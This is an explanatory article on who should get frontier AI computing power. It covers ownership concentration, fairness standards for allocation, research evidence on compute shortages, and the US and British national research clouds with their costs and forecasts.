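# Who should get frontier AI computing power: fair access and safety

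## What compute is and who has it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the chips that supply it. Most of these chips descend from graphics processors and are still called GPUs (graphics processing units). Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who holds them.

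A few large technology companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Proposals for spreading it more widely include national research clouds (publicly funded pools of computing for scientists), compute vouchers (subsidies that people can spend only on renting compute or paying to use AI models), universal basic compute (a share of AI computing capacity for every person) and setting aside a share for safety research.

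All of them raise the questions of who ought to get compute and what the recipients could do with it. The first is about dividing a scarce good, much like telescope time. The second arises because an attacker can use the same chips as a cancer researcher, and may not need many of them. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A scheme that seems to divide compute fairly can therefore still seem reckless because of what recipients could do with it.

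### Training, inference and GPU-hours

Training builds a model. The chips run text, images or other data through it, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust its parameters (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous amount of data. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters. Training is a large cost incurred before the model has any users, while inference costs little per request but its total cost grows with use.

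Developing AI models and running them both take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between research and development and inference. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments, and a minority to final training runs. So a programme that gives a research group just enough compute for one training run leaves out most of the compute a leading company uses to develop a model.

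Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and they give the size of a training run as its total FLOP. Public programmes usually hand out GPU-hours instead, a GPU-hour being one chip for one hour. Converting between them takes the chip's speed, the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and the number of seconds in an hour:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour

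The speed is roughly that of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that the field uses as a standard for comparison. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) equates 850,000 H100s with 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or a little over 10¹⁵ each. The 40 percent figure is the same paper's assumption for large training runs. Chips lose the rest mostly because they have to wait for data from memory or from other chips.

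The conversion lets us compare very different holdings. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. If all four were H100s running day and night for a year, they would provide 35,040 GPU-hours, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, could do the same work in a little over a minute.

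The GPU-hour is a loose unit because chips differ in speed. Statisticians therefore convert chips to "H100-equivalents" by comparing how many 8-bit operations (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) each can do per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s, so an award of 1,000 hours on a TPUv7 provides more than twice as much computing as the same award on an H100. Bogaart and colleagues report that newer chips can improve at inference far more than their raw speed suggests, so even the adjusted figure can mislead for that use.

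### Why compute can be shared out, and in what forms

Compute can be allocated by rule because two users cannot both have the same chip-hour, the operator can exclude anyone by refusing them an account, and usage is easy to measure, since cloud companies already meter it for billing. Unused chip-hours cannot be saved for later, so a programme that allocates slowly wastes some of its compute.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that communities could govern compute in the way some of them have long governed fisheries and irrigation systems. Economists call a fishery a common-pool resource, meaning that each user's catch leaves less for the others and that it is hard to keep people out. Compute that one user takes is likewise unavailable to others, but people are excluded from it by default, and someone has to decide whom to let in.

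Unlike computing power, a trained model can be copied without taking anything from whoever had it first. Once an open-weight model's parameters are published, nobody can reliably recall them, whereas an operator can still cut off a user's GPU-hours.

"Access to compute" can mean any of four things:

1. Hardware time. The recipient gets hours on actual chips and runs their own code. They can train a model, alter an open-weight one or study its insides. They need engineering skill, but they do not need to live near the machines, since a network connection will do. The operator knows how many hours someone has used and may know little about what for.
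2. Money for renting hardware. A voucher or grant lets the recipient choose a supplier. Its value moves with the market: GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30 percent in 2026 by the time Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) appeared in May, and after a rise of that size a fixed grant buys 23 percent fewer hours. The money ends up with whoever owns the chips, so vouchers can widen use while leaving ownership as it was.
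3. Use of a finished model. The recipient sends requests and gets answers, with no need to program anything. If the supplier keeps the parameters to itself and offers only a controlled interface (an arrangement called structured access), it can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. The recipient cannot retrain the model or look inside it.
4. A share of the income from compute. The recipient gets money that the chips earn and never touches a chip. This suits people who have no use for GPU-hours, which is most people. It gives them no new ability to do research or to check what AI companies say about their models.

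Recipients have the most control over the machine when they are given hardware time and the least when they are given income. The scope for misuse mostly shrinks as their control does. People who call for "wider access to compute" may need different forms of it, depending on whether they want every citizen to gain from AI or independent scientists to be able to test it.

Public compute is compute that a government pays for or arranges and allocates by rule instead of by price alone. It can take any of the first three forms. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, defines it loosely as government-funded provision for "particular groups". Somebody has to choose those groups, and most of the dispute is about that choice.

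### Who has it

Chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Between 12 and 16 million of those were probably running, because installation takes months. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that pace held through 2026, the chips sold by early December would come to roughly 60 million H100-equivalents. A count from the middle of the year fits this reasonably well. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that some 60 very large data centres, running or under construction in July, came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million. (The sites under construction blur the comparison, so this is a rough check only.)

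Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent it from cloud companies. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it) 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind could have been using anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million.

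Those five add up to about 6 million, probably less than half of what was running. The rest goes to smaller developers, to cloud customers of all kinds, and to the systems that pick advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users. A redistribution scheme could therefore reach a good deal of AI compute without taking any from the companies at the frontier. That may change, because OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world total triples. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and, if those growth rates continue, would have about 80 percent within five years.

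The figures for governments and universities are older and less reliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that in March 2025 companies held about 80 percent of the computing power in its dataset. Governments and universities together held about 15 percent, down from about 60 percent in 2019, and the rest had mixed ownership. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and since governments publish more about their machines than companies do, 15 percent is more likely too high than too low. The leading public machines were also growing more slowly, at 1.9-fold a year against 2.7-fold for the leading private ones. If all public and private computing power grew at those rates, the public share would have fallen to about a tenth by late 2026. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only the biggest machines.

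Public bodies can rent what they do not own, so their share of ownership understates what they could use. But renting takes money, and 85 percent of the academics in the 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing. What universities do have is uneven too. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023 researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 percent of the users of shared national machines and took about three-quarters of the computing time. (The division among countries is just as lopsided: 72 percent of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has landed in the United States.)

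Much of this concentration comes from fixed costs. A company has to pay for chips, buildings, power and cooling before it earns anything, and it may have to reserve scarce capacity years ahead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which compute makes better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more hardware. A university has no equivalent loop, because even an excellent model is unlikely to earn it enough to pay for a larger cluster.

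### Four standards of fairness

People who call an allocation unfair often have different standards in mind. Four of them come up again and again in arguments about compute.

Equal shares means every eligible claimant gets the same amount of compute, whatever they plan to do with it. Need means each claimant gets compute in proportion to what their task requires. Merit means compute goes to the best proposed uses, as judges rank them, until it runs out. Priority to the worst off means those who have least come first. It differs from need because it depends on the claimant's position rather than the size of their task, so a rich laboratory with a huge project has great need but no claim to priority.

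Suppose a programme has 12,000 GPU-hours to allocate and three applicants request a total of 20,000. Demand is then about 1.7 times supply.

| Applicant | Hours it already has | Request | Judges' rank | Equal shares | Need | Merit | Priority to the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large university laboratory | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Mid-sized laboratory | 5,000 | 6,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
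| Teaching college | 0 | 4,000 | 3 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 0 | 4,000 |

Depending on the standard, the large laboratory gets between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, and the college gets between nothing and its full request. Under equal shares and need, neither laboratory gets its full request. The shortfall matters more for compute than for many goods, because a laboratory that can complete only 60 percent of a training run may end up with no usable model. The need column also uses the requests as submitted, which gives every applicant a reason to inflate them.

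Scientific funders rely on merit more than any other principle. The argument for it is that computing hours go where they are likely to yield the most. But merit depends partly on past access to compute. Allen and Taufer describe a cycle in which well-equipped institutions can offer their researchers more support in competing for grants, win more of them, and use the money to compete again. Giving priority to the worst off would interrupt this cycle, but it could send hours to places without the staff to use them.

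Real programmes combine these standards. ACCESS, the US National Science Foundation's scheme for sharing out research computing, approves small requests quickly, which comes close to giving beginners equal shares, and judges large requests on merit through competitive review. EPSCoR, a separate foundation programme, gives some priority to the worst off by supporting competitive awards in states that have historically won less research money.

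None of the four standards specifies who counts as a claimant. A teaching college in Wyoming may be the worst-off applicant to an American programme and still have far better access to computing power than a university in a poor country. According to the World Bank, low-income countries together had less than 0.1 percent of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres in June 2025. Researchers in those countries may not be eligible to apply to the American programme.

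## What a shortage of compute does to research

The case for public compute assumes that scientists who are short of computing power would do more good research if they had more of it. Universities have far less than the leading AI companies. It is harder to establish how much research is lost as a result, because the groups with the most chips also tend to have the most money, the best-known names and first choice of students.

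### The 2024 survey

The figure of about four GPUs per academic researcher, which Allen and Taufer were still citing in November 2026, dates from April 2024. That month, for *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) circulated a questionnaire for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions around the world answered, about 60 percent of them doctoral students. The sample is small, and researchers who felt short of GPUs were probably more likely to respond.

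Respondents could typically keep their four GPUs for days at a time, but only a tenth had any access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chips. Two-thirds rated their institution's machines three out of five or lower, and some waited two or three days for a GPU. Universities have a good reason to avoid the cloud, so it is less worrying that 85 percent had no budget for it. A machine with eight A100s (the generation before the H100) cost less than $200,000 to own, against about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

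Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out how long training would take on such hardware. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. On four A100s, it would take 41 days with standard settings and 18 with careful tuning. The version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days even after tuning. So a university group willing to wait can train a small model from scratch, but most groups could not practically train one seven times larger.

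More recent figures suggest that academics have faster chips now, though not many more of them. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues extracted the hardware that authors reported in language-processing papers. The median set-up rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is almost exactly what four A100s deliver. That is growth of about 1.7-fold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold. (The comparison is loose, because the papers include some from companies and one project's set-up is a different thing from a world total.)

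Researchers who can use four GPUs at a time may also have to share them. In *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia*, Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues (2025) counted 2,241 GPUs for over 6,000 researchers at the main Australian institutions in October 2024, roughly one for every three researchers. The count excludes national machines and cloud services, and many of those researchers don't need a GPU.

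### Whether compute is the main constraint

A shortage of GPUs holds research back only if nothing else is limiting it first. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) report a 2022 survey of American AI researchers on this question. They compiled a list of about 31,000 people from papers in leading journals and conferences and from industry profiles on LinkedIn, and received 533 full or partial responses.

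Ninety percent of respondents called specialised knowledge or skill very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute first. Respondents gave up projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of compute. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry, though possibly on slower chips.

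This is good evidence that compute is not every AI researcher's bottleneck. But the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people worked on large language models. Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried most about running short, especially the academics among them. Some people also avoid the shortage by choosing other work, like the respondent who reported "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such researchers have no complaint about compute, even though the lack of it has shaped what they study.

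### Two studies of published papers

If compute improves research, papers that used more of it should do better. Two teams have tested this, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers on foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They picked 5,889 papers by keyword from the 34,828 that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and used a language model to extract GPU details from each one. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

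The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers. Citations rose only modestly with the number of GPUs, and more clearly with the chips' combined speed. Hao and colleagues also compared accepted papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn submissions to ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes its rejections. Those submissions had used less compute on average, but the two distributions looked very similar. The project's web page, *Chasing Compute*, nevertheless presents a link between compute and acceptance rates as a main finding, even though the evidence comes from only one conference.

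Chen and colleagues took 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they calculated

hardware capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

for the largest set-up it described. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of these papers with the most hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the total capability, but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations and 20 to 33 percent of the awards. Of these well-equipped papers, 14.5 percent reached the top tenth by citations, against 9.1 percent of the rest.

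After adjusting for year, conference, topic and team size, ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 points on a 100-point citation ranking within the same topic and year (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). On a second ranking the rise was 1.3 points, and the interval included zero. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation in rankings. In raw counts, however, ten times the hardware was associated with 61 percent more citations. The difference is probably larger there because a few hugely cited papers weigh far more in a count than in a ranking. Someone who cares mainly about rare breakthroughs might reasonably give the raw-count result more weight.

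The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both find that papers with more hardware get somewhat more citations and that most of the variation has other causes. They differ in how much those other causes affect their comparisons. Hao and colleagues compare average citations across institutions, and a rich university's average reflects its reputation and staff as well as its hardware. Chen and colleagues compare individual papers. When they also accounted for the authors' earlier citations, their experience and their institutions' standing, the estimate in that smaller sample fell from 3.1 points to 2.7.

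But their adjustment for topic may remove too much. Papers on language-model agents report using more hardware than papers on syntax. If extra compute lets a group move into a fashionable subject, comparing its paper only with others on that subject hides that benefit.

Both studies also depend on what authors choose to disclose. Only 16.5 percent of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection gave a number of GPUs, and 38.5 percent of those in Chen and colleagues' gave both a number and a model. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with the author's own answer for 140 papers, and 46 percent of those authors had used more GPUs than they had published, partly on experiments left out of the paper. Neither team could reliably measure how long GPUs ran, so eight A100s count the same whether they ran for an afternoon or three months. A project that sends all its requests to a company's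 model may also report no GPUs, even though it uses the company's chips.

Looking mostly at accepted papers could also make compute seem less useful than it is, because a project with one GPU may have needed an unusually good idea to get past the reviewers.

### Designs closer to cause and effect

A better test would compare similar projects that received different amounts of compute for reasons unrelated to their quality. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, found something close to this in XSEDE, the American programme for sharing supercomputers that came before ACCESS. A committee first judged how much time each project would need if supply were unlimited. Demand always exceeded supply, so every quarter the programme cut these amounts by a formula. If two projects each needed a million hours, one might get 600,000 in a crowded quarter and the other 800,000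 in a quieter one, a difference that has little to do with which project was better.

Across 711 projects, a 10 percent larger allocation led to 15 percent more papers. It also moved scientists towards newer and less popular topics, including ones they had not worked on before. Their papers drew fewer citations, although they appeared in journals of the same standard. More compute can therefore widen research while lowering citation counts, which Chen and colleagues use to judge it. It is surprising that the number of papers grew faster than the allocation, so the 15 percent figure is safer to treat as a sign of a real effect than as a rate for budgeting. XSEDE served many sciences, and AI research may respond differently.

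Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, studied a much larger jump, the arrival of the first computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Because similar universities got their machines years apart, Aldighieri and Malpassi could compare those that had a computer with those still waiting for one. In each group, they measured the gap in publications and citations between subjects that had relied heavily on hand calculation and subjects that had not. Ten years after installation, calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences were publishing about 15 percent more than other areas, and their papers received about 22 percent more citations.

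Citations rose here but fell under XSEDE. One explanation is that a first computer let scientists solve problems they already understood, while extra hours for people who already had a supercomputer went into more speculative work. If that is right, giving compute to people who have none will have a different effect from giving more to people who have plenty. But going from hand calculation to a computer was a far bigger step than going from four GPUs to eight.

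Other studies of university machines give mixed results, and they show how hard it is to separate the effect of compute from other factors. Apon and Ngo (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, found that having a supercomputer on site made research more efficient in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and history, but not in computer science. The result for history is suspicious because few historians used supercomputers. The method may have partly measured how well run or well funded a university was. In *Powering Innovation* (2026), Wang, Huynh and Tang report that universities with high-performance computing became more efficient at innovation, in part because the machines attracted top researchers. That benefits the university that buys the machine, but some of its gain may be a loss to the places those researchers left. According to the University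 of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*, the gains from a one-time purchase also fade quickly unless the university keeps investing.

### Fewer papers, narrower questions, less scrutiny

A fall in the number of papers would be the easiest loss to check, and there is little sign of one across the field as a whole. At the eight conferences Hao and colleagues studied, foundation-model work grew from 2 percent of accepted papers in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. Academics led 4,851 of the roughly 6,500 foundation-model papers in their whole collection, and industry led 1,425.

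Some universities may still have lost ground. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI centralizing research influence?* (2020) reports a study by Ahmed and Wahed of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences and crowded out universities ranked from 201 to 500. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this to deep learning, which made data and scarce specialists, as well as compute, more important.

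There is better evidence that a shortage of compute narrows researchers' choice of questions than that it reduces their output, though the narrowing is harder to see in publication counts. The scientists Boudou and McKeon studied changed topics when they got more time. In AI, only 17 percent of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents reported pre-training (the long first stage of training, on broad data), even for models under a billion parameters. Between 70 and 80 percent used their GPUs for lighter work, such as adapting or running existing models and training small ones. This narrowing also leaves some mistakes uncorrected for longer. When OpenAI published CLIP, a model that links images and text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to its training objective. More controlled experiments later showed that the objective deserved less credit, and Khandelwal and colleagues argue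 that the field would catch such errors sooner if smaller groups had the compute to run those experiments.

Allocation rules can also narrow the questions researchers ask. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) points out that an AI experiment often produces only the knowledge of whether a method worked, and that traditional allocation systems treat such runs as waste. A programme could therefore grant plenty of GPU-hours and still discourage exploratory work.

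The third possible loss is outside scrutiny of companies. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to Allen and Taufer, and Epoch AI could identify none from academia. In a 2024 paper cited by Chen and colleagues, Besiroglu and colleagues argued that if only the companies can afford to repeat their own experiments, everyone else has to take their word for what the models can do and how safe they are.

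The benefit of more compute depends on what a researcher wants to check. Testing how a company's model behaves takes the company's permission and money for requests, but hardly any hardware. Studying the model's internals requires its parameters, and more compute doesn't help if the company keeps them secret. With an open-weight model, the obstacle is memory. At two bytes per parameter, four A100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold at most 160 billion parameters, which leaves no memory for computation, and the largest open-weight models are several times bigger. Finding out why a model behaves as it does can require training several versions with one ingredient changed, which soon takes more compute than four GPUs can provide.

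Some scrutiny is clearly done on small machines. More than half of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents used their GPUs to analyse models, and Hao and colleagues found that papers on security used no more hardware than others. But these findings show only the hardware those researchers had, which may be less than they needed. Neither publication study sorts papers by whether they test a company's claims, so the argument that a shortage of compute reduces scrutiny rests more on reasoning than on measurement. It is still a strong reason for public compute, because an independent check on a widely used model can be valuable even if it leads to a single, rarely cited paper.

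### What the studies cannot show

Publication records include only finished work. They miss the student who drops an idea because the queue for compute is too long, and the college that never hires anyone in the field. Surveys can capture some of this, but only from people who stayed in the field.

None of these researchers followed comparable AI groups before and after an award of GPU time. The XSEDE comparison comes nearest, but everyone in it had already won an allocation. It can show what a larger award does for a successful applicant, but not what a first award would do for someone the programme turned away. A funder would need to know the effect of a first award to choose between a laboratory that already has 50,000 GPU-hours and a teaching college that has none.

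## National research clouds

Some national research clouds own supercomputers, while others mainly share out time on machines they don't own, which makes it harder to tell who is paying. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mostly shares time on others' machines. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began by buying two of its own.

### NAIRR from plan to pilot

In 2020 Congress asked for a plan, and a task force from government, universities and industry published one in January 2023. The task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing and data, with $750 million invested every two years to keep the hardware current. An operating organisation costing $55 million to $65 million a year would handle accounts, training and allocation, while outside providers would run most of the machines. The task force also wanted at least one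 machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters.

The pilot that opened in January 2024 had no budget on that scale. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and relies on contributions from others. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) lists 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners that contribute in kind, giving computing time, models, data or expertise instead of money. The early federal contributions included time on existing supercomputers such as Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Nvidia pledged support worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. (The face value of a credit probably overstates what it costs the company, which has already bought the chips.)

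Researchers and teachers at American universities, non-profit organisations and government laboratories can apply, and so can small businesses with federal grants. Applicants describe their project and say which of the available machines or services would suit it. If successful, they may get hours on a supercomputer, credit with a cloud company or use of a finished model. Users pay nothing, but the programme expects them to acknowledge it in their publications and report on what they did.

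The pilot reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the figure at about 900 after two and a half years, which means the pilot added users almost twice as fast in the later period. These counts are a poor measure of how much compute anyone received, because a class using cloud credits for a term and a group training a large model can each count as one. The projects in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* range from a model that identifies crop pests, trained on 134 million captioned images, to a simulated environment for testing whether AI systems can untie knots.

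### Who pays for NAIRR's chips

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award comes to $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought an operating organisation would need.

None of this money buys computing power for researchers. NSF's call for proposals prohibits using the award to acquire or operate the hardware for researchers' projects, or to hold competitions to fund new resources. NSF says the centre's staff will coordinate the providers, run a single national portal, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot.

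Federal agencies pay for their supercomputers through appropriations separate from NAIRR's, then set aside some time on them for NAIRR. One of these machines will be housed at the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, a $457 million NSF construction project. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, told Bruch that it would provide the infrastructure NAIRR users "will need for discovery at scale". Companies cover the cost of what they donate. The operations centre therefore doesn't control the supply of computing it manages, and its own award can't pay for a replacement if an agency retires a machine or a company stops giving credits.

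A second programme may add some hardware. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are partnerships among state and local governments, universities, industry and philanthropy. The hubs combine access to compute with training, so they could help teaching colleges that have neither GPUs nor staff who know how to run them. Spending the whole $100 million on chips at $30,000 each would buy about 3,300 and leave nothing for buildings, power or staff.

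### AIRR's machines and users

Britain paid for its machines directly. The first stage of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) cost £250 million and produced Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Dawn is much smaller, with about 1,000 Intel chips. The programme's official page, *AI Research Resource*, now lists another Cambridge machine, Zenith, in place of Dawn.

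Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran constantly. It cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Over five years of constant use, that is about 94p per GPU-hour, plus any running costs not included in the £225 million. Khandelwal and colleagues found a 2024 price for reserving older A100 chips from Amazon that works out at about $1.86 an hour. Owning can therefore save money for a national programme, as it does for a university, provided the machine stays busy for years.

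AIRR is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms, a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers from universities, industry and other British organisations can use a "Gateway" route, and smaller companies can use a "Rapid Access" route. Users must report on their work, much as in the United States.

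Awards vary widely in size. A University of Manchester group used 384 GPU-hours, or two days on eight GPUs, to adapt a weather model to predict air pollution. The Bristol page also describes a project on financial forecasting that used 50,000 GPU-hours, one on human movement that used 180,000, and one building language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish that used more than half a million. Prima Mente, a company developing blood tests for dementia, received a million GPU-hours through the Sovereign AI Fund, which is government-backed and gives start-ups investment and compute. That is about 2 percent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. The machine served around 1,000 projects in its first year.

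The government plans to spend more than £1 billion on making AIRR twenty times larger by 2030, a target it set in July 2025 in the *UK Compute Roadmap*. According to an official estimate in the *Compute evidence annex*, public-sector demand could also reach 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. Twentyfold growth over five years is about 1.8-fold a year. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so AIRR's share of the total could shrink even if it meets its target.

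### The 2026 evaluation

The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's set-up and first period of operation under a government contract worth £265,224. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, the aim was to find out whether the programme had led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI and safer AI. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the results, which came out in November 2026.

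The evaluators praised the set-up for being much faster than the several years government infrastructure usually takes. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of survey respondents thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two-fifths of users reported that access had led to new innovations, products or services.

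The evidence on construction and take-up is fairly solid because evaluators can check both. The survey is weaker evidence. People who have received free compute and hope for more have a reason to praise it, and "benefits outweighed the effort" is a low standard for a free service. "New innovations, products or services" could cover anything from a modified algorithm to a drug. The survey also can't show what users would have done without AIRR. Some would have rented chips or used a smaller machine, and others would have dropped the project.

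AIRR could get much better evidence because its selection procedure includes a lottery. In a fair draw, winners and losers differ only by chance, so following both groups for a few years would show how an award affects comparable applicants, including those who had never had one before.

The accounts of demand also differ. London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, though demand was starting to look constrained as new allocations began, particularly through Sovereign AI. The University of Bristol says that in every call for time on Isambard-AI, applicants have asked for more than was available. Both accounts can be true, because London Economics studied an early period, and a machine can have idle hours even after an oversubscribed call if projects start late or use less than their award, as they often do. Requests are also a poor measure of need, since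 applicants have reason to inflate them.

### Forecasting British demand

The government commissioned a longer-term forecast from Technopolis, another consultancy. Salmon reports its estimate that British users currently need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. That is about thirtyfold growth in five years, or roughly a doubling each year, which is slower than the recent growth in the world's supply.

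The starting figure is harder to believe. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives

33 to 40 billion GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 ≈ 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s, running day and night

That would be 6 to 8 percent of the roughly 60 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had probably sold worldwide by December 2026. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* estimates that Britain has only about 3 percent of the world's computing power. The figure is still possible, because British users can rent chips abroad and demand can exceed supply. By the same arithmetic, the forecast for 2031 works out to about 126 million H100s, twice as many as the world has now.

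Technopolis also estimates in its forecast that national programmes meet about 15 percent of current British demand, which is much harder to reconcile with the figures above. Fifteen percent of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours, and Isambard-AI, by far AIRR's largest machine, can supply at most 48 million. The other national machines cannot plausibly close a hundredfold gap. If both figures count the same kind of hours, at least one must be badly wrong. A likely explanation is that the 15 percent describes the people who answered the survey rather than all the compute that Britain uses.

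The survey in Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI* would tend to produce that kind of error. Technopolis acknowledges that respondents were disproportionately users of national facilities. The survey team asked for one response per organisation or research group and invited recipients to forward the questionnaire. A large company and a four-person laboratory could therefore each send one form, and nobody could know how many people had seen the invitation. Estimating a national total from these answers requires strong assumptions about everyone who didn't reply.

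The forecast is more useful as a guide to who wants compute. Technopolis also found that, over five years of publications, references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent. Those researchers probably need help and small awards more than a larger supercomputer.

### Six pounds for every pound

Alongside the evaluation, the government published a report estimating that its AI compute investments return £6 for every £1 of public spending. According to Contracts Finder, London Economics held a £214,422 contract to develop a framework for valuing such investments, so the estimate probably resembles the firm's earlier work on supercomputers. The closest example is its evaluation of ARCHER2, a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) estimates a return of £8.3 for every £1.

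The calculation divides total benefits by total public costs. The costs were £99.6 million for the machine and its operation, plus £411.9 million in grants for the research done on it. The benefits came to £4.27 billion, and 87 percent of them were spillovers, meaning gains to the rest of the economy when companies build on publicly funded research. Nobody can trace most of these gains from a particular computer to a particular product, so economists usually estimate them by applying an average rate of return from studies of other public research. A ratio built that way depends much more on the assumed value of British science than on anything specific to the machine.

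Leaving the spillovers out changes the result, and so does the choice of which costs to count:

| Benefits counted | Costs counted | Benefits | Costs | Return per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Machine and research grants | £4,266 million | £511.5 million | £8.3 |
| Without research spillovers | Machine only | £517 million | £99.6 million | £5.2 |
| Without research spillovers | Machine and research grants | £517 million | £511.5 million | £1.0 |

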